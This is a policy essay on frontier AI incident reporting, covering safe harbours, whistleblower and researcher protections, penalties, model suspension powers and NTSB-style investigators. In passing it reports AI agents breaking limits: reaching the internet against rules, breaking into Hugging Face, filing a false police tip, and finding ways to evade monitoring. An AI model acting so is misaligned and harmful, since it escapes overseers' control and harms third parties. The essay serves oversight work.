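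That figure exaggerates the effect, because the new system accepted many kinds of report that the old one did not. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which are easier to compare, roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. That is still a large rise, but it is a before-and-after count from one small country, and it measures reports rather than accidents. The reform also changed the reporting duty, the confidentiality and the punishments together, so the count can't show which of them mattered.

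Denmark is still a useful precedent because it combined a duty to report with protection for reporting. Protection alone seems less effective. CSET found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. In 2019, 14 years after Congress offered hospitals the legal privilege, the Health Department's inspector general found that 59 percent of the general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation.

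Surveys suggest that legal protection matters to individuals. Wei and Heim cite one in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The physicians were predicting their own behaviour, though, and may have been expressing a general dislike of lawsuits. The same research found that people still fear being identified even in anonymous systems.

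The environmental studies are more relevant because they concern companies. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the EPA's policy to disclose possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used data on these disclosures and found that facilities were more likely to come forward if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed, and also if they had recently been through an inspection or other enforcement. So immunity and enforcement seem to work together, as the earlier arithmetic on concealment suggested.

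Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. This is the best sign that protected reporting can accompany better safety. However, the facilities chose to disclose, so their managers may have been planning to clean up anyway.

Pfaff and Sanchirico are more sceptical in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). They compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. Developers under an AI safe harbour could similarly report minor lapses, such as a late form, but not serious incidents, such as an escaped agent.

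It is hard to know how much of this applies to frontier AI. A controller who reports an error mainly fears losing a job or a licence, and a law can remove most of that fear. An AI company also worries about losing customers, investors and ground to its few competitors, and no safe harbour can protect it from those losses. EPA disclosures mostly involved modest fines, whereas a serious AI incident could lead to claims for billions. Even in rail, most companies declined to join a scheme modelled on aviation's.

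There are also too few developers to settle the question statistically. Suppose a safe harbour raised the 40 yearly reports in the earlier staffing estimate to 50. If reports arrive at random, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two years by about 9.5 reports, so an increase of ten would prove very little. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, researchers would need about seven years of data before the reform and seven after. By then, the models and the number of incidents would be very different.

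If Congress pilots a safe harbour as GovAI suggests, it should therefore measure more than the number of reports. The receiving body could record how often the developer was the first to tell it about an incident, how many days the developer took to report it, and whether the first report identified the cause. A few dozen cases would be enough to show whether reports were becoming more candid, but not whether AI was becoming safer.

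### Objections and how to draft around them

A safe harbour that removed every sanction could reward carelessness, because a developer could cut its safety budget, wait for an accident and then report it. The EPA's split between punishment and savings addresses part of this problem well. Suppose a developer saved $4 million by dropping a monitoring system that its own safety framework required. The regulator could waive the punitive part of the fine for a prompt report but still collect the $4 million, so the developer would gain nothing by dropping the system.

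Excluding recklessness from the safe harbour stops it from protecting worse conduct, but also makes the protection less certain. Lawyers could argue for months about whether OpenAI was reasonable or reckless to resume its hacking tests two days after the 5 July discovery. A company that can't predict the answer will give the protection less weight when deciding how much to report. A statute can help by defining recklessness as going ahead despite actually knowing of a serious risk, and by requiring the regulator to prove it.

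A safe harbour may also deprive victims of evidence they need. The usual solution is to protect the report but keep the underlying facts available as evidence, as CIRCIA does. The patient in the hospital case couldn't show the jury the developer's report, but could still demand the agent's logs, read the engineers' messages and question the engineers under oath.

This reply is sound but incomplete. Logs from an AI agent can run to millions of lines, and a patient may not be able to afford an expert who can read them. Some victims won't even know that an AI agent was involved. The statute can deal with both problems by requiring the developer to give each affected party a separate, dated statement of what happened to them, which they can use in court. The safe harbour would cover only what the developer tells the government.

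Companies may also try to stretch the protection by calling an entire internal investigation preparation for the report. CIRCIA's "sole purpose" test helps prevent this, because an investigation that also guides repairs has more than one purpose. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, so the open-facts rule depends on the record-keeping duties described earlier. They also note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements to hide product defects. A developer that uses such a settlement to stop a victim from talking to the receiving body should not qualify for the safe harbour.

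Developers may also report everything to gain immunity. Over-reporting is already a problem in banking. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because they risk heavy fines for missing a suspicious transaction and almost nothing for reporting an innocent one. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts shows that high fines for failing to report can lead banks to file so much that investigators learn less.

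The open-facts rule removes most of the incentive to do this with AI incidents. Filing a document with the government doesn't make the original inadmissible, so a developer gains little by sending in its embarrassing emails. A leniency rule on fines still encourages over-reporting, so it should apply only to violations that the report describes clearly enough for an official to act on, and not to violations buried in a thousand unsorted transcripts.

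Information that developers share with each other needs separate treatment. The Frontier Model Forum lets members use one another's information only for stated safety purposes, which is a sensible condition to copy. It also argues that taking part in a sharing forum shouldn't trigger duties to report. That goes too far if it means a company could discuss its own serious incident with rivals and not tell the government. A statute could instead provide that sharing doesn't count as an admission, and leave the ordinary reporting deadline unchanged.

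Employees and outside researchers who report need their own protections, because a safe harbour for the company does not protect a worker whom the company wants to silence.

### A model clause

The following clause combines CIRCIA's bar on using reports as evidence with the EPA's treatment of fines. It is written for a federal statute with the staged reports and deadlines proposed earlier.

1. **Who qualifies.** A developer qualifies if it files its first notice and its fuller report on time, includes the important facts it knows, and cooperates with the receiving body. A developer may qualify by voluntarily reporting a near miss.
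2. **Public records.** Incident reports are exempt from federal and state records laws, whichever public authority holds them. This includes urgent notices to the police.
3. **Evidence.** Nobody may use a qualifying report, or a draft written only to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil case or an action for a fine.
4. **Facts.** Logs, messages, other records and the testimony of witnesses remain available to courts and regulators, even if the report mentions them or led someone to them.
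5. **Fines.** The regulator waives the punitive part of any fine for a violation that a qualifying report clearly describes. It still collects whatever the developer saved or gained by the violation.
6. **Repairs.** Officials may use any report to order a fix, warn others, investigate or restrict a dangerous model.
7. **Compensation.** Nothing here limits an injured person's right to sue. The developer must promptly give each affected party a factual statement that the party can use in court.
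8. **Exclusions.** The protections for evidence and fines don't apply if the regulator or an injured party proves that the developer acted deliberately or recklessly, falsified a report, or failed to carry out a fix it had promised after an earlier incident with the same cause. They never apply in a prosecution for a crime.
9. **Late reports.** A late report keeps only its exemption from records laws. The regulator may reduce a fine if the developer came forward before anyone else exposed the incident.

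The clause protects developers less than Moran's bill does, because investigators can follow the leads in a report without proving that they would have found the evidence anyway. Developers' lawyers will dislike that, but the waiver of punitive fines is a more definite benefit to the company than the chance to argue about where each document came from. Victims also don't have to win that argument before their case can begin.

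The late-report rule deliberately keeps a small incentive to report after the deadline. If a developer lost every benefit by missing the deadline, it would have no reason under this clause to come forward on day four instead of staying silent.

To see how the clause works, suppose an agent under test at a company called Alder uses a stolen password to enter a payroll firm's network and deletes files, costing the firm $3 million. An engineer at Alder confirms the break-in at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Alder files its first notice at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, 54 hours later, and its fuller report within the next 15 days. In that report, Alder admits that a manager had switched off a network filter that its published safety framework had committed it to using. Switching off the filter had saved the company $200,000.

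The regulator would otherwise have fined Alder $800,000, of which $200,000 was the saving and $600,000 was punishment. Under the clause, Alder pays only the $200,000 saving. It also has to restore the filter, because the regulator can use the report to order repairs. The payroll firm receives its factual statement and sues. The firm can't show the jury Alder's report, but it can use the logs to show that the filter was off, and its lawyers can ask the manager why. If the firm wins, it can recover the full $3 million.

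Now suppose the same thing happens at a company called Birch. Its engineer also confirms the break-in on Monday morning, but the lawyers hold the finding while they consider the company's position. On day 38 the payroll firm announces that it has traced the attack to Birch. Birch files its report on day 40.

Birch's report is exempt from records requests, which keeps the details of the attack away from other criminals, but the company has no other protection. The regulator can impose the full $800,000 plus a penalty for lateness, and the payroll firm can read the report to the jury, including the sentence about the filter. If Birch had filed on day 20, the report would still have been admissible, but the regulator could have reduced the fine because nobody had yet exposed the incident.

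Birch's lawyers might claim that the company didn't reasonably believe an incident had occurred until the review was finished. The engineer's Monday morning message would probably defeat that claim, provided the company had to keep it. Alder could also lose its protection if two colleagues had warned the manager that only the filter kept the agent off the internet, and the manager had switched the filter off anyway. The regulator would then have a good case for recklessness, and Alder would owe the full $800,000 despite having reported in 54 hours.

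## Detecting unreported incidents and penalising concealment

If a developer files no reports for a year, the regulator can't tell from its own files whether the developer had no incidents or did not report them, because the developer holds the logs. The regulator therefore needs other people to tell it what the developer left out, and penalties that make the developer take the risk of being exposed seriously.

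### Employees who speak up

Employees are usually the first to know about an incident. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet against the rules, about eight weeks before the company told the public about the Hugging Face breach. Any of those employees could have told a regulator, but at some risk to their job.

SB 53 reduces that risk for some employees. Frontier developers may not retaliate against a covered employee who discloses a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, although the National Law Review article describes this duty as applying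 to every frontier developer.

The protection is narrow, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices strange traffic may not qualify, and a contractor doesn't. The subject of the disclosure also has to qualify. California judged the Hugging Face breach below its reporting threshold, so to be protected, an employee who told the state about it would have had to argue that it revealed a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but only if they have reason to suspect a violation of law.

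Protection also depends on which office an employee reports to. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General and federal authorities, but its list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own reports. Employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about them every year from 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

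The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no whistleblower section. The House text lets any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee for doing so. The June draft that preceded the bill did protect employees, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

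| Text | Who it protects | What they can report | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Injunctions, among others |
| June 2026 federal draft | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal AI law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Nobody | Not applicable | None |
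| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations, failures to respond to a specific danger | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, also sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he may have meant to leave whistleblower protection to that bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version has never had a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That version and the FRONTIER Act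 will both lapse when this Congress ends.

Preemption makes the omission worse because the July text would probably displace SB 53's reporting duties. California's whistleblower chapter might survive, but the right to report violations of SB 53 would be worth much less if developers no longer had to follow most of that law. Congress could copy the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's coverage into the new bill and extend it to the staff of outside auditors.

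Some laws go further and pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same formula would be a weak incentive in California, where 30 percent of the maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, probably less than a senior engineer at a frontier developer earns in a year. With the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, it could even encourage delay, because an employee entitled to 10 percent would gain up to $100,000 for every day she waited before telling anyone. A reward for AI whistleblowers should therefore be larger for those who come forward early.

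### Researchers, victims and the public

Outsiders exposed two of the 2026 cases, the German wiki and the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody who received Claude's visa forms or its false police tip seems to have noticed anything odd. Reports from victims are a poor way to detect incidents in which an agent only fills in a form, though they work well when it breaks something.

Researchers can look for problems that victims miss, but they take a legal risk. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher may have to break the developer's terms of service, and the company can then close her account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows disclosure rules, and a technical commitment to protect researchers from losing their accounts over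 such research.

These would be voluntary promises. The Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not charging good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a new administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it may not help someone who studies whether a model deceives its users.

A statute could turn both commitments into law for researchers who test only their own accounts or systems they have permission to use, copy no more data than they need to prove the problem, and promptly tell the developer and the receiving body. Researchers would also have to withhold dangerous details for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while the developer fixes the fault.

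One objection to protecting outside researchers is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The duty to report promptly largely addresses this, since criminals would not want to notify the government. Biology is harder, because a developer has good reason to suspend any account that keeps asking how to make a pathogen. For that work, the law could protect only researchers who register their projects in advance. Even with full protection, outsiders can't see inside a company's test environment, so they will mostly find incidents that have already reached someone else's systems.

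The public channels need some redrafting too. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Under both, members of the public are also expected to explain why an event is a critical safety incident, which a hospital technician with a misbehaving agent can't do. A short form with fields for what happened, when and to which system would get more useful answers. The earlier staffing estimate allows time to read every public report.

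### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor with access to internal records can find incidents that no outsider knows about. Illinois already requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the main feature that sets its law apart. The White House Accord also calls for outside auditors but does not require them to report incidents to the government.

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of review, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. Very large developers would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework itself was good enough. OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs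 measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The annual auditor could have no financial interest in the developer. The developer couldn't make payment depend on the result, and would have to give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems needed for the work. An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident and demand the IVO's supporting materials. That partly makes up for the office's lack of a general power to demand documents, but only for the few companies in the top tier.

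These are strong provisions for checking safety plans. As a check on incident reporting they have some holes:

- Neither review has to compare the developer's incident reports with its logs.
- An IVO may refer violations of the bill's verification section to prosecutors. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the bill gives an IVO no express power to refer a hidden incident.
- The Under Secretary gets an unredacted copy of the annual compliance audit, but the Attorney General, who would have to bring the case, is entitled only to a redacted one.

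Congress could fill each of these gaps with one sentence of legislation. According to the Politico story that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan's rewrite would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The rewrite would also be a good opportunity to add a check on incident reports.

An auditor's search method matters as much as their access to records. Suppose a developer hid an incident involving 40 of the million agent sessions its monitor had flagged. An auditor who read a random 1 percent of the flagged sessions would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33). If the incident involved a single session, the chance would be one in a hundred. Auditors would do better to start from the company's own reactions, such as alerts that woke an engineer at night or the legal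 team's list of open matters, and ask why each one did or didn't lead to a report.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months and can notice things that no document request would cover. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's November agreements with four groups let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These arrangements are voluntary, and the company sets the scope. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face breach, the agreed period of review didn't cover the warning signs in May. A statute should let embedded evaluators tell the body that receives incident reports about a suspected unreported incident, whatever their contract says.

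### What concealment costs under each law

The maximum penalties differ enormously.

| Text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day |
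| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's account of a Wall Street Journal report. At that rate, it takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The actual maximum could be much lower, because the Commission uses turnover from the preceding financial year and OpenAI has been growing fast.

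Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's penalties cover inaccurate information as well as missing reports. The FRONTIER Act is weaker because its ban on knowingly inaccurate statements applies to the public report that accompanies a new model and doesn't mention incident reports. Deliberately lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Extending the bill's civil rule to incident reports would let the Attorney General seek a fine on a lower standard of proof.

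Fining a company may not deter the person who decides whether to report an incident. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and the public learned of the breach only a year later, from the company's new management. Uber paid $148 million to settle with US states. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to probation.

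The obstruction charge was possible only because the FTC happened to be investigating an earlier breach at Uber. Prosecutors might not be able to bring the same charge against an AI developer that hid an incident when it was not under investigation. A frontier AI statute could make it an offence to knowingly conceal a reportable incident, and could require a senior officer to certify each year that the company has reported everything it had to. The offence should require actual knowledge, because engineers would avoid jobs that might involve deciding what to report if honest mistakes could send them to prison.

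### Suspending a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary finding, and the order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
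2. **Final order.** The Secretary must publish written reasons, with any necessary redactions. The order lasts 90 days and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding based on current facts.

Orders would generally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid an order by releasing a slightly different copy. Courts could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Until the final order was issued, they could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

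The fine for ignoring an order may be too small to deter a developer. If a single model brought in half of a $50 billion company's revenue, it would earn about $68 million a day. A developer that kept it running would be fined up to $10 million a day for one violation, so it would still earn more than it paid. The main deterrents are the court injunction that the Attorney General could get and the prison sentence of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully breaks the order or directs others to. Congress could strengthen the civil fine by setting it at $10 million a day or the model's daily revenue, whichever is higher.

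The bill lets the Secretary order a suspension only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could hide a dozen incidents without giving grounds for an order. Even the Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have met that threshold. A narrower power would suit reporting better. The regulator could pause only the test or use that caused an incident until the developer filed its overdue report.

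The power may also discourage companies from reporting, since a developer could fear that its report will lead to a suspension. The high threshold helps, as does a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without any such procedure. A developer that knows the grounds, the time limits and the route to court has less reason to hide a weakness.

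The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model and cut off its users, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office. That requirement is sensible because a company can't follow an order to stop a model without the means to do it. It also seems feasible, since the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had tested rolling back a model worldwide within 12 hours. Neither bill would make it possible to recall weights that people have already downloaded.

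The bill's reporting duty is less useful because it excludes both incidents during structured testing and systems that the company doesn't offer to others. It would probably have missed the breach that prompted it, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

### When reporting pays

The earlier arithmetic on concealment assumed that exposure costs a company the same as reporting, plus the fine. In practice, being found out often costs more, because customers and judges dislike a cover-up. Let R be the cost of reporting, p the chance that a hidden incident comes out, F the fine for hiding it, and D everything else the company loses if it is found out. A developer that thinks only about money reports when

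R < p(F + D).

In an invented example, a developer with $50 billion in revenue has an incident that would cost it $150 million to report (R), mostly in lawsuits and lost customers. If the incident came out some other way, the company would lose $300 million (D) plus the fine (F). These amounts are modest for a company of this size. Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above R / (F + D). The last column applies if a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $60 million. It can't cut the cost to zero, because customers may still leave and victims can still sue.

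| Maximum fine for hiding the incident | F | Chance of discovery needed | With a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 50% | 20% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 50% | 20% |
| FRONTIER Act, hidden for 100 days | $100 million | 38% | 15% |
| FRONTIER Act, hidden for a year | $365 million | 23% | 9% |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 8% | 3% |

The fines in California and New York add little to the deterrence from D, since the required chance of discovery would still be 50 percent without any fine. If the company puts that chance at 10 percent, only the EU's maximum fine makes reporting cheaper than concealment. With a safe harbour, the FRONTIER Act's fine for a year's concealment would also make reporting cheaper, but both states' fines would still be far too low.

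A higher chance of discovery can make reporting financially worthwhile where the state fines alone can't. Suppose victims expose 10 percent of hidden incidents, protected employees another 10 percent, outside researchers 5 percent and a competent auditor 20 percent. If these routes are independent, the chance that at least one exposes an incident is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8), or 38 percent. Together with a safe harbour, that would be enough even in California. The routes aren't really independent, because an incident that leaves few traces is hard to find by any of them, so the true figure would be lower.

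Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission fined this company $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, the required chance of discovery would rise from 8 to 33 percent. A state could replace its fixed amount with a percentage of revenue, but its regulator would still have to be willing to use that power.

The FRONTIER Act's daily fine encourages companies to report on time, but it can discourage a company that has missed the deadline from reporting at all. Reporting after 100 days would cost the company up to $250 million ($150 million for the report and $100 million in accumulated fines). If it instead stayed silent for the rest of the year, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, its expected cost would be about $67 million. The late-report rule in the model safe harbour clause would fix this by letting the regulator reduce the fine.

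### The temptation not to look

Heavier penalties can make ignorance more attractive, because a developer doesn't have to report an incident it never discovers.

Suppose the same developer is deciding whether to search its old test logs. The search costs $5 million, and there is a 30 percent chance that the logs contain a reportable incident. If they do and the company doesn't search, there is a 10 percent chance that an outsider will expose the incident, which would cost the company $300 million. The company would face no fine, because it didn't know about the incident. The expected cost of not searching is 0.3 × 0.1 × $300 million, or $9 million.

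Under either fine, searching costs a company more than not searching. With California's $1 million fine, a company that found something would hide it, and searching would cost it about $14 million on average. With the EU's maximum fine, it would report what it found, and searching would cost it $50 million on average. The larger fine leads the company to report what it finds, but it also raises the extra cost of searching from $5 million to $41 million.

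This leaves out the benefits of searching, such as fixing a fault before it causes something worse. Anthropic searched its logs even though no reporting law clearly required it to, so companies don't think only in these terms. But a lawyer asked to approve a voluntary search would see the problem.

The best response is a duty to monitor for incidents, because it removes a company's incentive to stay ignorant of them. Existing texts only partly establish such a duty. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify incidents, but each company writes its own. The EU Code of Practice is more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, its signatories must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. The institute found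 no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI told it that internal protocols existed.

A fuller duty would cover agents in training, testing and internal use as well as released models. It would also require a developer to search its records when a competitor discloses a new kind of incident, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement. If a developer fails to run the required monitoring, the statute should treat the developer as having known what the monitoring would have shown. Unlike the EPA's safe harbour, this one has to cover incidents found through the required monitoring or searches.

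Checking a company's monitoring is much easier than checking for concealment, which requires finding a hidden incident. To check monitoring, an auditor can stage harmless incidents and count how many the company notices. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, did something similar at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the company's monitoring. They also learned that when they started their work, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

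The fine for neglecting this duty can be fairly small, since an auditor is likely to notice. If a yearly audit had an 80 percent chance of detecting a failure to search, a fine of about $51 million would cancel the $41 million advantage of not searching. With the safe harbour, searching would cost $23 million on average, and a fine of $17.5 million would be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily rate, a company's fines would reach that figure in 18 days. The statute should never base the fine on how many incidents the monitoring finds, because the developer with the best monitoring would then pay the most.

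## Investigating incidents and making sure the lessons are used

An incident report is the developer's own account. The developer chose which logs to read and which employees to ask, and it may have misunderstood the incident. An investigator needs to be able to examine the evidence and contradict the developer.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. That September, Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably obtained the key. By November it had told a federal review board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. An official who had read only the September explanation would have thought Microsoft knew how the key was stolen.

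Outside researchers who depend on a developer's permission can't fully solve this problem. GovAI finds that the voluntary investigations of 2026, including the one into the Hugging Face breach, produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The usual model for an independent investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Airways Magazine's *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because regulators may themselves have contributed to an accident. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board must investigate every civil aviation accident and can choose which lesser incidents to examine, according to the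 National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*. By law, it can subpoena witnesses and documents.

The board also relies on the companies involved, because it can't employ a specialist in every aircraft and engine. Under its party system, an airline or manufacturer lends technical staff who report to the NTSB. Nobody in a legal or litigation job may take part. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that these companies check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose findings, but the board excludes them from the analysis and from writing the final report.

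An AI investigator would need this kind of help even more. Air crash investigators can take the wreckage away, but the evidence from an AI incident is mostly on the developer's servers, in formats its engineers understand best. Investigators would therefore need the power to copy logs and run the model, as well as the developer's help in interpreting what they find.

The rule against lawyers may meet resistance. National Law Review advises companies to conduct AI incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the results. A statute can preserve that privilege and still require the company to give investigators its logs and access to its engineers.

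The NTSB can't fine anyone or order an airline to change anything. The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil action for damages over the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies this bar to the report that contains the NTSB's findings on cause, but courts can still admit the investigators' separate factual reports.

That boundary can cause disputes. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a federal court in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology* struck out an NTSB report and parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, despite the argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible. An AI investigator should publish its facts and conclusions in separate documents, so that an injured person can use the facts without a dispute over the conclusions.

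The NTSB's main weakness is that others can ignore its advice. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that aircraft had come too close to each other near the same airport thousands of times before. Bloomberg's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy blamed organisations that had failed to act on readily available data and repeated recommendations.

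Since 2008 the board had recommended equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. More than a year after the crash, Congress was still arguing over whether to require it, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). So even a respected investigator needs another body that can make its recommendations binding.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and its possible successors

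The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which questioned Microsoft, in February 2022. President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order had called for a board modeled on the NTSB, according to PubK's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The board's members were government officials and private-sector experts who kept their regular jobs. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

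Microsoft cooperated, and the board's April 2024 report still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. This is good evidence that a board without the power to punish can criticise a company harshly. It is weaker evidence that voluntary cooperation is enough, because Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government and so had strong reasons to cooperate.

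In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese hacks of American phone companies. The administration could end the board's work without asking Congress because Congress had never established the board by statute, although a Senate committee had held a hearing on its work a year earlier (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

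Two bills would create a successor. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would set up an independent board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November 2026, would put a board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that this board would need a majority vote of its members to open an investigation.

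| Board | Legal basis | Access to evidence | Power to punish | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Statute | Subpoena | None | Operating |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Voluntary | None | Disbanded January 2025 |
| Markey's board | Bill | Subpoena | None | Proposed |
| ROOT CAUSE board | Bill | Bill would set the rules | None | Proposed |

Markey's design is better for frontier AI because a board inside CISA would find it awkward to criticise CISA. The five members of his board would need Senate confirmation, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Given the Supreme Court's June ruling, a statute wouldn't stop a president from dismissing them, but the board's powers and duties would remain in force until Congress repealed them.

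Both bills are mainly about cyber incidents, so they might not cover a model that deceives its developer or sends the police a false tip. CSET proposed an independent agency for AI incidents of every kind, but there may be too few serious cases to justify a large one. If a big investigation takes 1,300 hours, as in the earlier staffing estimate, four a year would need 3.25 full-time employees and cost about $1 million. A small permanent team with a list of outside experts on call would probably be enough.

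### What an AI investigator has to establish

An investigator who concludes that an agent "went rogue" hasn't explained the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a more useful method, adapted from aviation and other fields that treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

**System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the behaviour that training rewarded, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). These factors stay the same from one use to the next, so one fault can cause many similar incidents.

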